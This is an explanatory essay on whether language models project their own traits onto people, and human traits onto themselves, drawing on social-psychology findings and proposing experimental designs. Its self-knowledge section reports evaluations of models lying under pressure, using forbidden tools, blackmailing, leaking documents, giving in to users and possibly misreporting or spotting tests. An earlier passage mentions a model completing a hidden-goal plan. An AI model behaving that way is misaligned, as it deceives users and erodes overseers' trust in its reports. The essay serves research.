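# Do AI systems project their own nature onto people?

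## What would it mean for an AI system to project its nature onto people?

In the psychology of social judgement, projection is the habit of reading one's own traits, knowledge or opinions into other people. A keen cyclist overestimates how many colleagues would like to cycle to work. A teacher who has known algebra for thirty years cannot see why a pupil is stuck. Most research on projection concerns people judging other people, but AI systems now make the same kind of judgement when a chat assistant decides how to explain something to a beginner or estimates how long a job will take a team. Such a system differs from people far more than they differ from one another, so assuming they are like it could lead to large errors. It could also make the opposite mistake of taking itself for something like a person, because it learned mostly from human writing.

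### Where a language model gets its picture of people, and of itself

The AI systems discussed here are language models, neural networks that developers train on text. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, explains why this simple task teaches the network so much. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a network needs some grasp of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a reference, unaware that David is after the same job, it has to keep track of what each of them wants and what Linda doesn't know. The network learns some human psychology without being explicitly taught it, because people wrote the text, and what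 people want and believe helps determine what they write next.

In post-training, which comes after pretraining, developers lay out text as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", then adjust the network to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as a character that the network builds from the many characters it learned in pretraining. They say they don't know how complete this account is.

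A model learns what it can report about its own nature from post-training and from text about AI in its training data. Plain statements about an AI can be enough to teach a model to behave like it. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training included no demonstration of the behaviour. Fiction also influences models. When Marks and colleagues started the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with half a sentence about hiding a secret goal, the model completed it with a plan to make paperclips, a stock motif in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this.

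A model has an enormous, mostly first-hand record of people to learn from, but very little evidence about itself. People wrote nearly all of its pretraining text before it existed, and what they wrote about AI concerns older systems, imaginary ones or AI in general. Even technical writing often describes AI in human terms, so a model trained on it learns about its own kind in a vocabulary made for people. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, used an automatic measure of whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence about a system better than "it". Among computer-science abstracts that mention language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% by December 2024.

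### Two errors that run in opposite directions

*Self-to-human projection* is an error a model makes about people because of its own traits or its beliefs about itself. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to write a 150-page operating manual. The whole manual stays in the model's input as it writes, so a definition from page 6 is about as available on page 140 as it was on page 7. If, because of this, the model writes page 140 for a reader who remembers page 6 word for word, it has projected. But human authors also overestimate how much their readers remember, and a model that had only copied this habit from them would write the same page without projecting. Distinguishing the two cases requires tests designed for that purpose.

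In *human-to-self projection*, a model wrongly applies to itself what is true of people. For example, an assistant asked for a small piece of code might promise it "in two weeks", a sensible estimate for a freelance programmer with other clients, then write it in a few minutes. Researchers have measured how models estimate their own speed, but some odder cases are anecdotal. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model that was running a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie.

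Both errors differ from the mistakes that people make about models. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes two of those mistakes. Anthropomorphic bias is attributing human qualities to a model without justification. Anthropocentric bias is holding a model to human standards without justification, and refusing to count an unfamiliar way of solving a problem as real competence. Human-to-self projection looks like anthropomorphism in which the model judges itself. A researcher looking for it can easily slip into ordinary anthropomorphism, for instance by taking "let me have another look at your code" as proof that the model thinks it has eyes, when the phrase may only be an idiom.

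### How people misjudge one another from their own case

*The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) gave the best-known form of human projection its name. In the study, 320 Stanford students read short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket tells the student that a crew has just filmed them praising the shop, and asks them to sign a release so the film can be used in a commercial. Students who said they would sign guessed, on average, that 75.6% of their peers would sign, while those who said they would refuse guessed that 57.3% would sign. In a later study with a real choice, an experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board. Those who agreed thought that about 62% of their peers would agree, while those who refused thought that 33% would.

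Sixty percent of the students did agree, so the willing group's estimate was close to the truth. This is consistent with the theory, because Ross and colleagues define the effect as relative. A person who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few others would, but should still find the choice less deviant than the rest of us do. The effect is a difference between the estimates of people who made different choices, so a single estimate cannot show it, whether or not that estimate is accurate.

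The finding has held up. In the teaching chapter *False Consensus Effect*, Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári report that a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found a moderate effect. They list several explanations: people mix with others like themselves, their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative, and they find it comforting to think their behaviour is normal. Of these, only the second applies readily to a language model.

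Someone who knows nothing else about a group of people can reasonably use themselves as evidence, because they are a sample of one from the human population. A language model's own response is not such a sample, so it is evidence about people only to the extent that training has made the model's responses track theirs.

People project their knowledge onto others, as they do their opinions. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) challenged the standard economic assumption that a well-informed trader can reproduce the judgement of a less-informed one. Their better-informed participants could not ignore what they knew, even when ignoring it would have earned them more. Market forces reduced the error by about half.

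*Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposed a mechanism for such errors. A person starts from their own view and adjusts it in steps until the estimate seems plausible for the other person. Because they stop at the first plausible estimate, it tends to be too close to their own view.

One of their experiments used answering-machine messages that could pass as sincere or sarcastic. Participants first read whether the caller had loved or hated a comedian's show, then heard the caller recommend it, and judged whether a friend who lacked the background would hear sarcasm. With no time pressure, participants who knew the caller had hated the show expected the friend to hear sarcasm 50% of the time, and those who knew the caller had loved it said 45%, a difference too small to be meaningful. With three seconds to answer, the figures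 were 66% and 28%. A reward for accuracy had the opposite effect. Students who had tasted Coke and Pepsi with the names in view guessed, on average, that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell the two apart. With a $50 prize for accuracy, the average guess fell to 54.4%, closer to the true figure of 50% measured in a separate group.

Epley and colleagues also expect people to anchor on themselves less often when the other person belongs to a radically different group, because one's own view then seems irrelevant. By the same logic, a language model that represented itself as utterly unlike people might never start from its own case, while one that represented itself as roughly human would not have this reason to avoid doing so.

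### Simulation or theory?

Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1980s about how people work out what others think. Simulation theory holds that people use their own mind as a model of the other person's. For example, a chess player imagines being the opponent, decides what to do given the opponent's goals, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Theory-theory holds that people instead apply a body of mostly tacit knowledge about minds, including principles such as that, other things being equal, people do what they believe will get them what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) borrows a comparison with aircraft. An engineer can predict how a plane will behave in bad weather from aerodynamic theory, or by building a model of the plane and testing it.

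Simulation theory predicts egocentric errors. If people use their own decision-making process to work out what someone else will decide, they have to set aside their own beliefs and preferences. That takes effort, and some of those beliefs and preferences still affect the prediction. The curse of knowledge is the usual example.

Saxe (2005), in *Against simulation*, accepts that example but argues that other errors are not the kind simulation would produce. In one experiment, a child and an adult watch as someone moves a hidden bead from a dish of red and green beads into a bag. Only the child learns that the bead is green. Asked what colour the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly answer "red". A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who projected their own knowledge onto the adult would say "green". The answer "red" makes sense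 if the child is applying a false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong. Adults apply false rules too. In a study of married couples, each partner predicted that the other would claim too much credit for good events and too little blame for bad ones, but both in fact took about as much responsibility for bad events as for good ones. *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* offers simulationist explanations for several such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the consensus is now that people both simulate others and apply rules about them, in proportions nobody has established.

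The dispute changes when the judge and the judged are different kinds of thing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett remarked that someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in the wind can only draw on what they know about bridges. Two defenders of simulation, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman, accepted his point about the bridge but replied that people can simulate each other because they are alike. A language model fits neither case neatly, because its machinery is very different from a brain but training has shaped its output to match what people write.

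If a model judges people by running its own processes, its errors should make people seem more like the model than they are. A model that solves equations easily would underestimate how hard pupils find them, and a more capable successor would underestimate this even more. If the model instead applies a theory that it learned from text, its errors should resemble those of human folk psychology, such as crediting people with too much rationality, and should not change with the model's own abilities. Applying a theory can still involve projection, though, if the theory assumes that people resemble the model.

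A child has beliefs and desires well before it has a theory of anyone else's, but a language model learns to represent the characters in human writing before it learns to represent the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that certain patterns of internal activity appear when the model processes text about sarcastic or secretive people, and that injecting these patterns makes the Assistant sarcastic or secretive too. If the Assistant is built largely out of representations of people, we should expect human-to-self projection by default. Self-to-human projection can begin only once the model has traits or self-beliefs that people lack.

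People do something a little like the default error. According to Saxe, the psychologist Daryl Bem observed in the late 1960s that people who explain their own actions often make the same mistakes as outsiders who have only read about those actions. Bem concluded that people use one general theory of behaviour for themselves and everyone else.

### Projecting a trait and projecting a belief

The definition of self-to-human projection includes two possible causes, the model's traits and its beliefs about itself, so the word "belief" needs some justification. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then checked whether a single hidden number per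 case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. These predictions ranked cases correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and did much worse for weaker ones. In what follows, "belief" means such a stable pattern in answers and behaviour, and implies nothing about consciousness. The experiment tested beliefs about patients, games and social-science studies, so it doesn't show whether a model's statements about itself are equally consistent.

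A trait, by contrast, is a fact about how the model works, regardless of how it describes itself. For example, a model can produce a page in seconds, has taken in more case law than any lawyer could read, and does not tire after a thousand questions. A model's self-beliefs can completely contradict its traits. Suppose a developer trains a model with an encyclopaedic knowledge of chemistry to describe itself as a helper that knows only the basics. The model will overestimate what students know if its own knowledge influences its estimate, and underestimate it if it reasons from its self-description.

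A model can project a belief about itself onto people whether or not the belief is true. For example, a model that has learned to say it has no feelings and only predicts text might treat a grieving user's distress as mere output, which would distort its view of the user. The model does not need any unusual trait to do this, as long as it applies its description of itself to other minds.

The two directions of error can also hide each other. The assistant that promises code in two weeks has a false belief about its own speed, picked up from people. If it then uses that belief to estimate how long a human programmer would need, it will answer "two weeks" and be right. A correct answer about people is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes them from itself.

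## How can projection be told apart from other mistakes about people?

Suppose a teacher asks a language model what share of her students will solve tomorrow's maths exercises. The model estimates 75%, but only 40% do. The model solves nearly all such exercises itself, so it may have projected its own ability onto the class. But it could instead have picked up an optimistic view of students from its training text. We can't tell which happened from the size of the error.

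### Four other ways to get people wrong

People write down mistaken theories about one another, so a model can learn those mistakes without any reference to itself. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* that models expect people to choose between gambles more rationally than people actually do. They point out that people also expect too much rationality of each other.

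Training text can also mislead a model even when no author holds a mistaken theory. Liu and colleagues note that blog posts, news articles and books go through rounds of editing that remove errors and bad reasoning. A model that learned about mathematicians from published proofs would see very few of their failed attempts. Surveys could help distinguish this explanation from copied folk psychology. If the model copied a common belief, people should hold that belief too. If editing misled the model, people who see unedited work, such as teachers who mark homework, might not share its mistake.

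Post-training is another possible cause, because it rewards answers that human raters approve of. Raters tend to prefer answers that are correct, fair and polite, while real people are often wrong and sometimes vindictive. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, each made up of a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and an assistant version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games of several rounds, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but in a separate set of one-off games the assistant version did better in 57 of 71. Within the bargaining game, too, assistant versions were usually more accurate in the first round and almost always less accurate from the second, once the players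 had a history to react to.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training teaches models how people are supposed to behave. These norms predict simple, isolated decisions fairly well, but they are a poor guide to how someone treats a partner who has just cheated them. The result doesn't rule out projection, though. Post-training also changes how a model would itself play the game, so a model that had become more cooperative and assumed that people were like it could produce the same pattern.

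The simplest explanation for a mistake is ignorance. A model that knows little about thirteen-year-olds in Portugal may guess somewhere near the middle, overestimating them on hard exercises and underestimating them on easy ones. Before accepting this explanation, a researcher should check that the model lacks the knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a model can fail a test because of how the question is asked. They cite work by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of two sentences was better English and also compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar than the explicit answers did. Similarly, a model that is bad at stating percentages might still rank exercises correctly by how hard students find them, so it makes sense to ask for both.

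### A formula for the model's estimate

A simple formula puts projection and its main rivals side by side:

*model's estimate for people = constant + a × the human truth + b × the model's own answer + c × what people believe about each other + error*

In the classroom example, the human truth is the percentage of students who solve an exercise, and the model's own answer is the percentage of its attempts that succeed. Researchers can survey what people believe about each other, for instance by asking adults to guess how many students will succeed. With these figures for a few hundred exercises, they can use regression to find the values of the constant, *a*, *b* and *c* that best reproduce the model's estimates.

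For a perfect judge, *a* would be 1 and everything else zero. A model that only repeated common beliefs would have a *c* near 1. Ignorance would give a small *a* and a large constant, and edited text that makes everyone look equally clever would also raise the constant. If a model projects, *b* should be above zero, so when two exercises are equally hard for students and people believe they are, the model should still give a higher estimate for the one it solves more reliably.

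A correlation between the model's estimates and its own answers would be easier to check, but it can be badly misleading. A model might copy all its estimates from common belief, so that *b* is zero. If people think fractions are easy and proofs are hard, and the model happens to do well on fractions and badly on proofs, its estimates will closely match its own results even though those results didn't influence them.

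Adding common beliefs to the formula solves this problem only if they sometimes differ from the model's own answers. If the two figures were identical for every exercise, *b* = 0 with *c* = 1 would fit the data as well as *b* = 1 with *c* = 0, and more exercises of the same kind would not help. The researcher needs exercises where the figures differ. Suppose a model is bad at reading the time from photographs of clocks, which most adults find easy and expect others to find easy. Projection would lead it to underestimate people, while copying common beliefs would not.

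The formula also has no term for the correct answer. When a question has a right answer, a strong model usually chooses it, so training that pulls the model's estimates towards right answers will inflate *b*. A researcher can add a term for correctness, but can separate the influence of the right answer from that of the model's own choice only by using questions the model gets wrong.

### When is it reasonable to judge others by oneself?

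A judge's own answer can be fair evidence about other people, so even a true positive value of *b* is a mistake only if the judge gives that answer too much weight. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) illustrates the difference with an example in which 70% of filmgoers like actors A and B, and 30% like C and D. A filmgoer who likes A, B and C might guess that 80% of people like each of those three and 20% like D, or might guess 60% for each of the three and 40% for D. Both sets of guesses follow the filmgoer's own tastes perfectly, but the first exaggerates how popular the three liked actors are, and the second, on the whole, does not.

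To detect the exaggeration, Krueger and Clement correlate people's own answers with their errors, meaning the estimate minus the true figure. They call a positive correlation a truly false consensus effect. The correlation is 0.66 for the 80/20 guesses and −0.17 for the 60/40 guesses. In one experiment, 122 students said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", then estimated how many people would agree with each. On average, the students' answers had a correlation of 0.35 with their estimates and 0.16 with their errors, so they relied on themselves more than the evidence justified. The effect was no smaller among students who read an explanation of the bias beforehand, saw the true figure after each estimate, or both.

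A positive *b* suggests that a language model's own answers influence its estimates, and the correlation with errors shows whether that influence is too strong. If a model's only information about a class were its own results, and it gave them exactly the right weight, *b* would be positive but the model's errors would be unrelated to its results.

How much people should rely on their own answers to predict other people's depends on how typical they are, and they don't seem to adjust for this. The students in Krueger and Clement's study relied on their own answers to about the same degree whether or not those answers were typical, so the least typical students tended to show the largest bias. A model that solves almost every exercise is very untypical of a maths class, so the same habit would lead it to make larger errors about the other students.

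### An invented example with two models

In a hypothetical example, a model solves 95% of a set of exercises, students solve 40%, and the model predicts that students will solve 75%. If the model started from its own score, it corrected for 20 of the 55 points between that score and the students', or 36%. This would be consistent with anchoring and adjustment, but the model would make the same prediction if it had read the 75% figure in a teachers' magazine.

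A weaker sister model that learned from the same text might solve only 60% of the exercises, 20 points more than the students. If it also starts from its own score and corrects 36% of the gap, it will lower its estimate by about 7 points and predict that the students score 53%. If both models instead copied their prediction from text, the weaker one will still predict about 75%.

In the formula, subtracting one sister's estimate from the other's removes everything they share, including the students' real ability and what people believe about it. Apart from error, this leaves only *b* times the difference between the models' own scores. If the weaker sister scores 35 points lower and its estimate is about 22 points lower, *b* is about 0.64, which is the share of the gap that the models failed to correct. If the weaker sister instead predicted 64%, *b* would be about 0.31, which would suggest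 a mixture of copying and projection.

In real sister models, the one that is weaker at maths probably also knows less about students. If it guessed "about half" out of ignorance, its answer would be very close to the 53% that projection predicts. An easier set of exercises would distinguish the two explanations. If students solve 90% of the easier set and the weaker sister still solves only 60%, projection with the same correction would give an estimate of about 71%, while a guess of "about half" would stay at 50%.

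### Changing the model while people stay the same

In the strongest design, a researcher changes one model's ability, or its beliefs about itself, and checks whether its estimates for people change, instead of comparing two different models. Altering the model doesn't affect how good students are at maths, for example, or the text the model has already learned from, so if the estimates change, something about the model caused it.

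Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) made an early attempt at this in *People will agree what I think*, using the stories from Ross and colleagues' false consensus study. They had each model play 40 different students. When the models were free to choose, their answers barely varied from student to student. In the story where a film crew asks to use a supermarket interview, GPT-4 agreed as all 40 students and Claude 3 Opus refused as all 40. Choi and colleagues therefore told each model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of people would agree. All four models tested showed a significant false consensus effect in three of the four stories.

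The weakness of this experiment is the role-play. A model playing a student who signed the release may be predicting what such a student would say, including the false consensus effect. People can predict this effect in each other. When Krueger and Clement told students that another person had agreed with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", the students expected that person to estimate that 66% of people would agree. When told that the person had disagreed, the students expected an estimate of 48%. A model that had learned this fact about people could reproduce the effect in character without projecting anything of its own.

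A cleaner experiment would change the model's view of itself without asking it to play a human. Researchers can do this by steering the model, training it on new statements about itself, or putting such a statement in the prompt. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) used steering to make models claim consciousness.

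A model can project either its actual ability or its beliefs about that ability, so each needs a separate experiment. To change ability, a researcher might train a copy of the model on extra maths without telling it that it has improved. The training material shouldn't mention how students cope, since that would directly change the model's picture of people. A second copy should get the same amount of training on something irrelevant, in case training of any kind shifts the model's estimates of people's ability. To change the model's beliefs about itself, the researcher could tell an unmodified copy that it solves 60% of the exercises, when it really solves 95%.

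Telling a model its score also gives it information about the exercises. If a strong solver fails 40% of them, they must be hard, and any sensible judge would lower its estimate for students. Krueger and Clement's second experiment suggests a way to separate this inference from projection. They compared the influence of a student's own answer with that of another student, supposedly picked at random. Statistically, the two answers should carry equal weight, but a student's own answer shifted the final estimates by 21 points, while the other student's answer shifted them by less than 10. A researcher could likewise tell a model sometimes that it scored 60%, and sometimes that an equally capable model did. Only the extra effect of the model's own score would be egocentric.

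### Which controls does the experiment need?

If an engineer lowers a model's opinion of its own maths ability and its estimate of students' ability also drops, the model may have become pessimistic about everything. The researcher can check this by asking the same question about AI systems in general, other named models, animals and fictional beings. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) use a control of this kind by asking models to predict their own behaviour and then that of "capable AI agents in general". If the estimate drops for other AI systems but not for students, the model has generalised from itself to its own kind without projecting onto people. Fictional beings are also useful because no text records how the inhabitants of a newly invented planet do in maths, so the model has no figure to copy.

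An equal drop for everyone is harder to interpret, because the model could be pessimistic or could be projecting onto anyone it has to judge. A question that doesn't involve anyone's ability, such as the share of rainy days in Lisbon, helps to tell the two apart. Pessimism might change that answer too, which projection gives no reason to expect.

A non-human control can help tell projection apart from copied folk psychology. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reason step by step and predict which gambles people of various ages and a monkey would choose. Its predictions for people had a correlation of about 0.97 with always choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. For the monkey, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high. Few people believe that monkeys calculate average payoffs, so copied folk psychology is a poor explanation for the monkey result. The model may have solved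 each gamble itself and attributed its solution to whoever was choosing, which would be projection, or it may have given too little weight to the word "monkey".

The experiment also needs questions for which researchers have measured the human answer. Otherwise they can show that changing the model changed its estimate, but not whether the estimate became more accurate. Ideally they would collect the human data after the model's training ended, because a model that had memorised the published results would look free of projection on those questions but might still project on new ones.

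Finally, the researcher has to rule out a general tendency to agree or to give high numbers. Half of the questions can ask what percentage of students will solve an exercise, and the other half what percentage will fail. A model that projects its own success should give high answers to the first kind and low answers to the second, while a model biased toward high numbers will give high answers to both. For questions about minds, the researcher can replace mental attributes with physical ones such as durability, as Kim and colleagues did in one of their checks.

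A model might attribute attractive qualities both to itself and to people, so a test for projection also needs to rule out flattery. Krueger and Clement faced the same problem with their students, who tended to agree with socially desirable statements and to expect others to do the same. They asked the students to rate how desirable it was to agree with each statement, and the bias remained after they statistically removed the influence of those ratings.

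### The same test in reverse

A correlation between a model's descriptions of itself and its descriptions of people doesn't show whether its view of itself shaped its view of people or the reverse. To test for human-to-self projection, the researcher reverses the formula, so that the model's estimate for itself depends on the truth about the model, the model's beliefs about people, and what people have written about AI. Human-to-self projection predicts that the model's beliefs about people affect its estimate for itself when the other terms are held fixed. The matching experiment changes what the model learns about people and leaves the model otherwise unchanged.

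A researcher could test the assistant that promises code in two weeks by adding to the prompt that programmers at this firm work only two days a week, so the job would take them five weeks. This changes neither the job nor the assistant, so if the assistant now promises the code in five weeks, it is applying the programmers' working hours to itself. Telling the assistant that programmers find the job difficult would be a worse test, because a difficult job might take the assistant longer too.

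Apparent human-to-self projection can also have other causes. A model may underestimate itself because it has read about the failures of older AI systems, or because its developer trained it to describe its abilities modestly. In either case, its estimate should stay the same when the programmers' hours change. The researcher should also ask the model how long another AI system would need, and how long an ordinary program such as a spreadsheet would take over a calculation, to see whether it applies human working hours to anything that does a job. The researcher can easily get the true figure by timing the model.

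The model may also say "two weeks" only because programmers often say it when they accept a job. The researcher can test this by giving the model a decision that depends on the estimate, such as whether a customer who needs the code this afternoon should wait for it or hire someone else. The model will tell the customer to hire someone else if it believes the estimate, but may tell the customer to wait if it said "two weeks" out of habit.

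## What do models know about themselves?

A model can project its self-knowledge onto people only if it has some. If Claude and GPT describe themselves in much the same way, and both descriptions fit the average AI assistant, then neither model has much self-knowledge to project. They would instead project a common opinion about AI.

### Where a model could learn about itself

A model can describe itself accurately without examining itself, because it can learn the description from text about AI and from post-training. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the network design it uses) because its developer trained it to say so. Similarly, people can know their blood group from a card in their wallet.

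Models also get information about themselves from the prompt. Developers usually put hidden instructions before a conversation, and these often begin with the model's name. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o the names GPT and Gemini and a list of good and bad words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. On the public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name in 98% of its choices. Through the interface for programmers, which leaves out the hidden instructions, it did so in 53%, about what chance would give. Without those instructions, GPT-4o apparently couldn't identify itself. When the researchers asked it "Which version of Claude are you?", it answered that it was Claude 2.0.

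Adding one line that identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT restored its preference for the name GPT, which it favoured in 94% of its choices. When the line identified it as Gemini instead, the figure was only 0.2%. So one sentence can supply part of a model's self-model, and the model acts on that sentence whether or not it is true.

A model might also have information about its own internal states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* uses hunger to explain what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that outside observers lack. People know they are hungry without having to observe their own behavior. It is much harder to establish whether language models have anything like this than whether they have read about themselves.

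### Can models predict their own behaviour?

To test self-knowledge, Blandfort and Pawar measured how models behave in nine evaluations, then asked the models to predict the results. Six of the evaluations covered general knowledge, demographic bias, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, choosing answers that earn points over answers that are true, lying under pressure, and using forbidden tools. Two more made the model an airline agent and measured how often it broke company policy and how often it passed customers on to a human. The last contained scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak documents.

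The test had twelve model entries. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested once with reasoning on and once with it off.

The test of giving in to users shows how the scoring worked. A model answered exam questions in a range of subjects, and after each answer a user insisted that a different option was correct. Blandfort and Pawar recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject, then asked it how often it would do so. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual rates across subjects. It would be close to 1 if the model predicted higher rates for the subjects where it gave in more often, and 0 if its predictions were no guide to the differences between subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so it scored 0.

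The average correlations across all evaluations and models were low:

| What the model saw | Its predictions about itself | Its predictions about "capable AI agents in general" | Other models' predictions about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is small enough to be noise, so a model probably predicts its own behaviour about as well when the question doesn't mention the model. The last column shows that, on average, what other models say about themselves predicts a model's behaviour at least as well as what it says about itself. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. The predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the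 behaviour of the model that made them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others.

Models didn't use their own records better than an outside analyst did, either. When Blandfort and Pawar showed each model how it had behaved in other parts of an evaluation, its predictions reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst with the same records, reached +0.28.

Models behave almost alike on general knowledge, where the same subjects are hard for all of them, so little is specific to any one model. They differ a great deal in the bias evaluation, where they make yes-or-no decisions about loans, jobs and parole for applicants of different ages, races and genders. Yet questions about "you" and questions about AI agents in general both scored +0.26 there, so similarity between models doesn't explain the equal scores.

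Blandfort and Pawar checked whether a model's predictions about itself added anything to what they could already infer from the other models' behaviour. When the model could see the exact questions, its predictions added a little (+0.12), mostly in the evaluations of bias and of giving in to users. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, or just careful reading of the questions.

### Flattery, concealment and scale

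The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the evaluation of general knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know how they behave but won't admit it, using a method that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. The model sees a list of behaviours and states only how many it would engage in, without revealing which ones. Across six smaller models and four evaluations, this revealed no hidden self-knowledge, with an average correlation of zero. Models did suppress some information in the evaluation of forbidden tools, where they denied almost everything about themselves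 but gave informative answers about AI agents in general. However, the information they held back was general knowledge about AI. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting, or rule out that some models behaved unusually well because they recognised a test.

The three frontier models did not predict their own behavior detectably better than the smaller models did. In the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, their unaided predictions scored 0.02 higher (95% confidence interval −0.12 to +0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. Where the frontier models did improve, they also became better at predicting other models, which suggests they have a better theory of AI assistants in general. Models also fail to predict which exam questions they will get wrong, which matters when they judge how hard those questions are for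 students.

### Why not train a model on its own record?

The obvious remedy is to measure a model's behaviour and train it on the results. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models. They showed each one a few example questions, asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes" to, and trained it to give the measured figure.

All four learned to predict these figures better, but the training also changed how they behaved. A model's behaviour and its statements about that behaviour come from the same network, so adjusting the network to correct the statements can alter the behaviour too. Llama 3.3 70B's answers shifted about five times as much as those of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, and Llama's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. The researchers could measure the new behaviour and train again, but that might change the behaviour again. Gemma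 changed so little that one round of training was nearly enough.

The models also improved mainly on tasks similar to those they were trained on. Training them to predict how often they would answer "yes" did not consistently improve their predictions of what they knew or how readily they would give in to users. Training also made the models more typical, so any sensible guess about AI models fitted them better. This, rather than self-knowledge, explained part of the apparent gain in the bias evaluation.

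### Predicting a single answer

There is better evidence for a much narrower ability. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of the answer they would give to a prompt, such as its second word. They also trained a different model on the same record of the first model's answers, to test whether it could predict them equally well. Llama 70B was right about its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about its own answers 49.4% of the time, while Llama was right about GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. The models failed when the answers were long, and they could not predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

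Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by working out what it would say, then reporting the property it was asked about. This would give the model an advantage over an outsider, but it doesn't require the model to observe its own thinking. Similarly, a person asked whether their answer to a sum would be even can do the sum and check.

Each model predicted its own answers better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by one model being better at prediction overall. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a subtler objection. Models with different training may learn different things easily, and a model might learn its own habits more easily for that reason alone. The advantage also doesn't always appear. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about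 how their own answers would change if the prompt changed. Neither model did better on claims about itself than the other model did after training on the same claims. Both models are far smaller than those in the 2024 experiment, and the task was different, so this result limits the earlier finding but doesn't overturn it.

An even simpler explanation for some apparent self-access is that the model is guessing from text that another model could also read. Researchers had reported that, after writing a sentence, a model could tell its own "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But Song and colleagues found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models' temperatures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites this result as evidence against privileged access. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026),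 a model that has to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, and another model can make the same guess from the prompt and the sentence.

Models can learn to predict their single answers without learning how they tend to behave. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the 2024 style of training with newer models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its predicted and actual rates of behaviour only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers tentatively suggest that a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt already contains information about its coming answer, so training only has to teach the model to report that information. But the model doesn't compute in any one conversation, they suggest, how often it gives in to users across hundreds of them.

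*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) suggests that this barrier isn't absolute. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines according to hidden weights for noise, price and three other attributes. They gave the model only the correct choices, then asked it in separate conversations to state the weights.

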